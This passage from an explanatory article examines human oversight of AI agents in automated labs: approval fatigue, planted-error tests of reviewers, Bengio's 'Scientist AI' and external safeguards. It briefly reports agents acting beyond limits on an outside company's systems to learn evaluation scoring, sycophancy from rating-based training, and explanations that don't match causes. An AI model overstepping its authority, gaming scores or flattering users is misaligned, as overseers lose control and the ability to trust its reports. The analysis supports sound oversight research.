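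The audit also depended on AI. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the messages and traced the decisions, and people checked samples. When one person checked whole chains of events, such as an error from its origin to its repair, they confirmed 62 to 86% of them, depending on the kind of chain and the session. Two OpenAI models confirmed 79 to 94%. Most corrections still involved several participants when Luthra and colleagues counted only the chains that both OpenAI models had confirmed.

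An audit of this kind can't count errors that nobody noticed, because they leave no correction in the record. A session with few corrections may have gone well, or everyone may have missed the problems. The agents' stated reasons should also be read with some caution, since a language model's explanation doesn't always match what caused its action.

Reviewers are better able to detect faulty procedures when they have the full record of an experiment than when they have only the final report. Luthra and colleagues cite a 2026 study of AI research systems in which reviewers often couldn't detect such faults from the finished papers, but did substantially better with the complete logs and code.

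### The argument that agents push people out

Everything described so far relies on people who pay attention and understand the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that using AI agents erodes both attention and understanding, a problem it summarises as "oversight degrades the overseer".

Part of their case is that when an agent keeps asking for permission, people develop approval fatigue and click "yes" without reading. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can follow. And people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, particularly if they see it before forming their own view. Reviewing can also be dull. In the protein project's six numbered rounds, two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws, so a reviewer would have checked about 240 sound plates for each flawed one.

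Supervision also requires skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": operators of an automated plant get little practice because the machine handles the ordinary cases, yet they have to take over in the rare cases it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues see the same pattern in programmers who supervise coding agents. Experienced programmers often trust an agent to follow its plan and assume that code is correct if it passes the tests.

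They add that bad supervision can train worse agents. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success, and tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour those summaries. A similar failure occurred when ChatGPT began to flatter users after it was trained on their ratings.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Research on attention to automated systems goes back decades and covers many jobs. The evidence that people lose skills when they use AI agents is much newer, and much of it comes from programmers' own accounts or from other tasks. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a chatbot, which is very different from supervising a laboratory. Nobody has yet followed a group of scientists for several years to see whether they become worse at spotting bad experiments.

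Direct evidence from laboratory work is mixed. The trade magazine R&D World describes tests of AutoLabs, a set of agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robot. The results improved significantly when an expert engineer worked with the agents, but even the expert missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When people without that expertise answered the agents' questions, the instructions were less accurate than when the agents worked alone. The tests covered only five experiments on one machine, but they show that adding a person doesn't always help.

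Laws such as the EU's AI Act list what a human overseer must be able to do, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that such rules hardly address whether people can realistically do it.

### Measuring and protecting attention

Mitchell and colleagues recommend interrupting people less often and making each interruption more useful. An organisation can define what an agent may do without approval, as in Toronto, and let people review related actions together. It can also have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, rotate them between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI.

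The most useful suggestion may be to plant errors deliberately and see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a laboratory hides 20 faulty designs among 580 plates and has a program remove them before the robots start. If the reviewer finds 14, her estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46 to 88%. At that rate, she would catch both of two real flaws only about half the time. The laboratory would then know that it needs another check, which it could not have learned from a record of 580 signatures.

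Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of mistakes that someone thought to plant. A reviewer may find every wrong volume and still miss a concentration that looks normal but is dangerous with a new ingredient. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

They argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that clearer explanations will be enough, because a tired person may not read them and a wrong explanation can be persuasive. These are good reasons not to wait for people to adapt, but they don't show that adaptation is impossible.

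### Supervising the larger decisions

Another reply is that people shouldn't be checking individual steps. Le Cong, a Stanford University professor who co-founded a company that makes laboratory AI, argues in the trade magazine GEN that AI should carry out experiments while scientists set the objectives and constraints, manage the risks and interpret the results. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that if software handles the details of planning, scientists have more time to work out what the data mean while the experiment is still running.

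The X-ray sessions offer some support for this. The scientist asked for 23 changes to how the experiment ran, such as a new objective or search region. A person can consider that many decisions carefully, but not 36,000 mixtures. The median time from request to first measurement was 22 minutes, whereas Luthra and colleagues say that complex changes at the same instrument could previously wait months for the next session.

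But some of the scientist's most valuable corrections concerned details. Someone who looked only at objectives and conclusions would have missed the grid on the plot. Bainbridge's irony also applies to larger decisions, because people learn to set sensible constraints partly by doing experiments and seeing them go wrong, which today's senior scientists have done but their successors may not have.

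Cong compares the arrangement to a self-driving car: people choose the destination and the car drives. He cites figures that such cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The comparison is less reassuring for automated experiments, because anyone can tell when a car has crashed or gone to the wrong address, but it took outside experts to find the A-Lab's errors.

Supervising the larger decisions also works only if agents stay within their limits. Cong suggests telling them, "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval," which is sensible but works only if the agent follows the instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI test agents acted on an outside company's systems, mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored, according to the evaluation group METR. In the Toronto system, separate software refuses disallowed requests, so the limits don't depend on the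 agent's cooperation. The drivers in the Model Hardware Standard enforce limits in a similar way.

Zhu and Cai suggest a rule of "justified delegation", under which people let an agent do more only when there is evidence that they can trace its actions, limit its authority, detect failures, recover safely and intervene effectively. By this standard, there is enough evidence to let the Toronto agent measure prepared samples overnight. It would need further tests, including one of the emergency stop, before anyone let it mix the chemicals.

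### An AI that designs experiments but doesn't run them

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose avoiding the problem of controlling AI agents by building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and doesn't act. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Researchers could ask it which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, then decide whether to run that experiment.

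The main attraction of such a system is that it would have no goals, and so no reason to game a score or resist correction. It would also consider several explanations at once. If built this way, the software that assigned a probability of 100% to the eighth yeast gene would ideally have kept some probability for a gene that nobody had listed. Nobody yet knows whether a very capable system can work this way.

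Human review slows some experiments more than others. A day of review adds about 1% to a three-month study of mice. But the robot that mixed food colouring tested a mixture every five minutes. A person who had to start each run would have to stay beside the machine all afternoon, and would probably stop reading the proposals long before the end. Overnight work, such as the agent's eight and a half hours in Toronto, would need a night shift. People could approve experiments in batches, but then later experiments in a batch couldn't use the results of earlier ones.

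An AI also seems to need to act to learn some skills. With help, Genentech's agent learned about the bubbles by trying different settings on the real machine. An AI that only answers questions would need people to try things and report what happened.

Separating advice from action does not keep people in control if they carry out whatever the system recommends. A laboratory that always runs the top suggestion has built a closed loop that includes a person, and the system still determines which evidence anyone sees. This arrangement is safer than giving an agent direct access to equipment, because a person can refuse, but approval fatigue makes refusal less likely over time.

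Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI to guard other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. This would restore much of the lost speed. As with SafeOpt, the safeguard works only if the probabilities are accurate and the threshold makes sense for the whole campaign. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 per action, an agent that takes 465 allowed actions could have a 4.5% chance of causing harm at least once.

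### Orders from outside the laboratory

Someone following an AI's advice doesn't need to own a laboratory, because some companies run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. Cong considers it fairly unlikely that an AI could cause physical harm by itself, since somebody would still have to make and release the product. The people who accept orders at these companies are therefore an important safeguard.

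Such a laboratory can verify its customers' identities and check their orders. Many companies that make DNA already do both, and compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms. A laboratory that runs whole experiments also has to consider the materials, the procedure and the likely product. Liu and colleagues point out that the checks in the Toronto system control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

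Automated campaigns make screening harder because the customer can't provide a full list of experiments in advance. The laboratory could approve the search space at the start, let software screen each new order, and send anything unusual to an expert. False alarms would limit how cautious the software could be. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 36,000 mixtures, an expert would need 60 hours to review those 360 at ten minutes each. An order can also look harmless when its purpose isn't stated, so the expert may need to ask the customer what the experiment is for.
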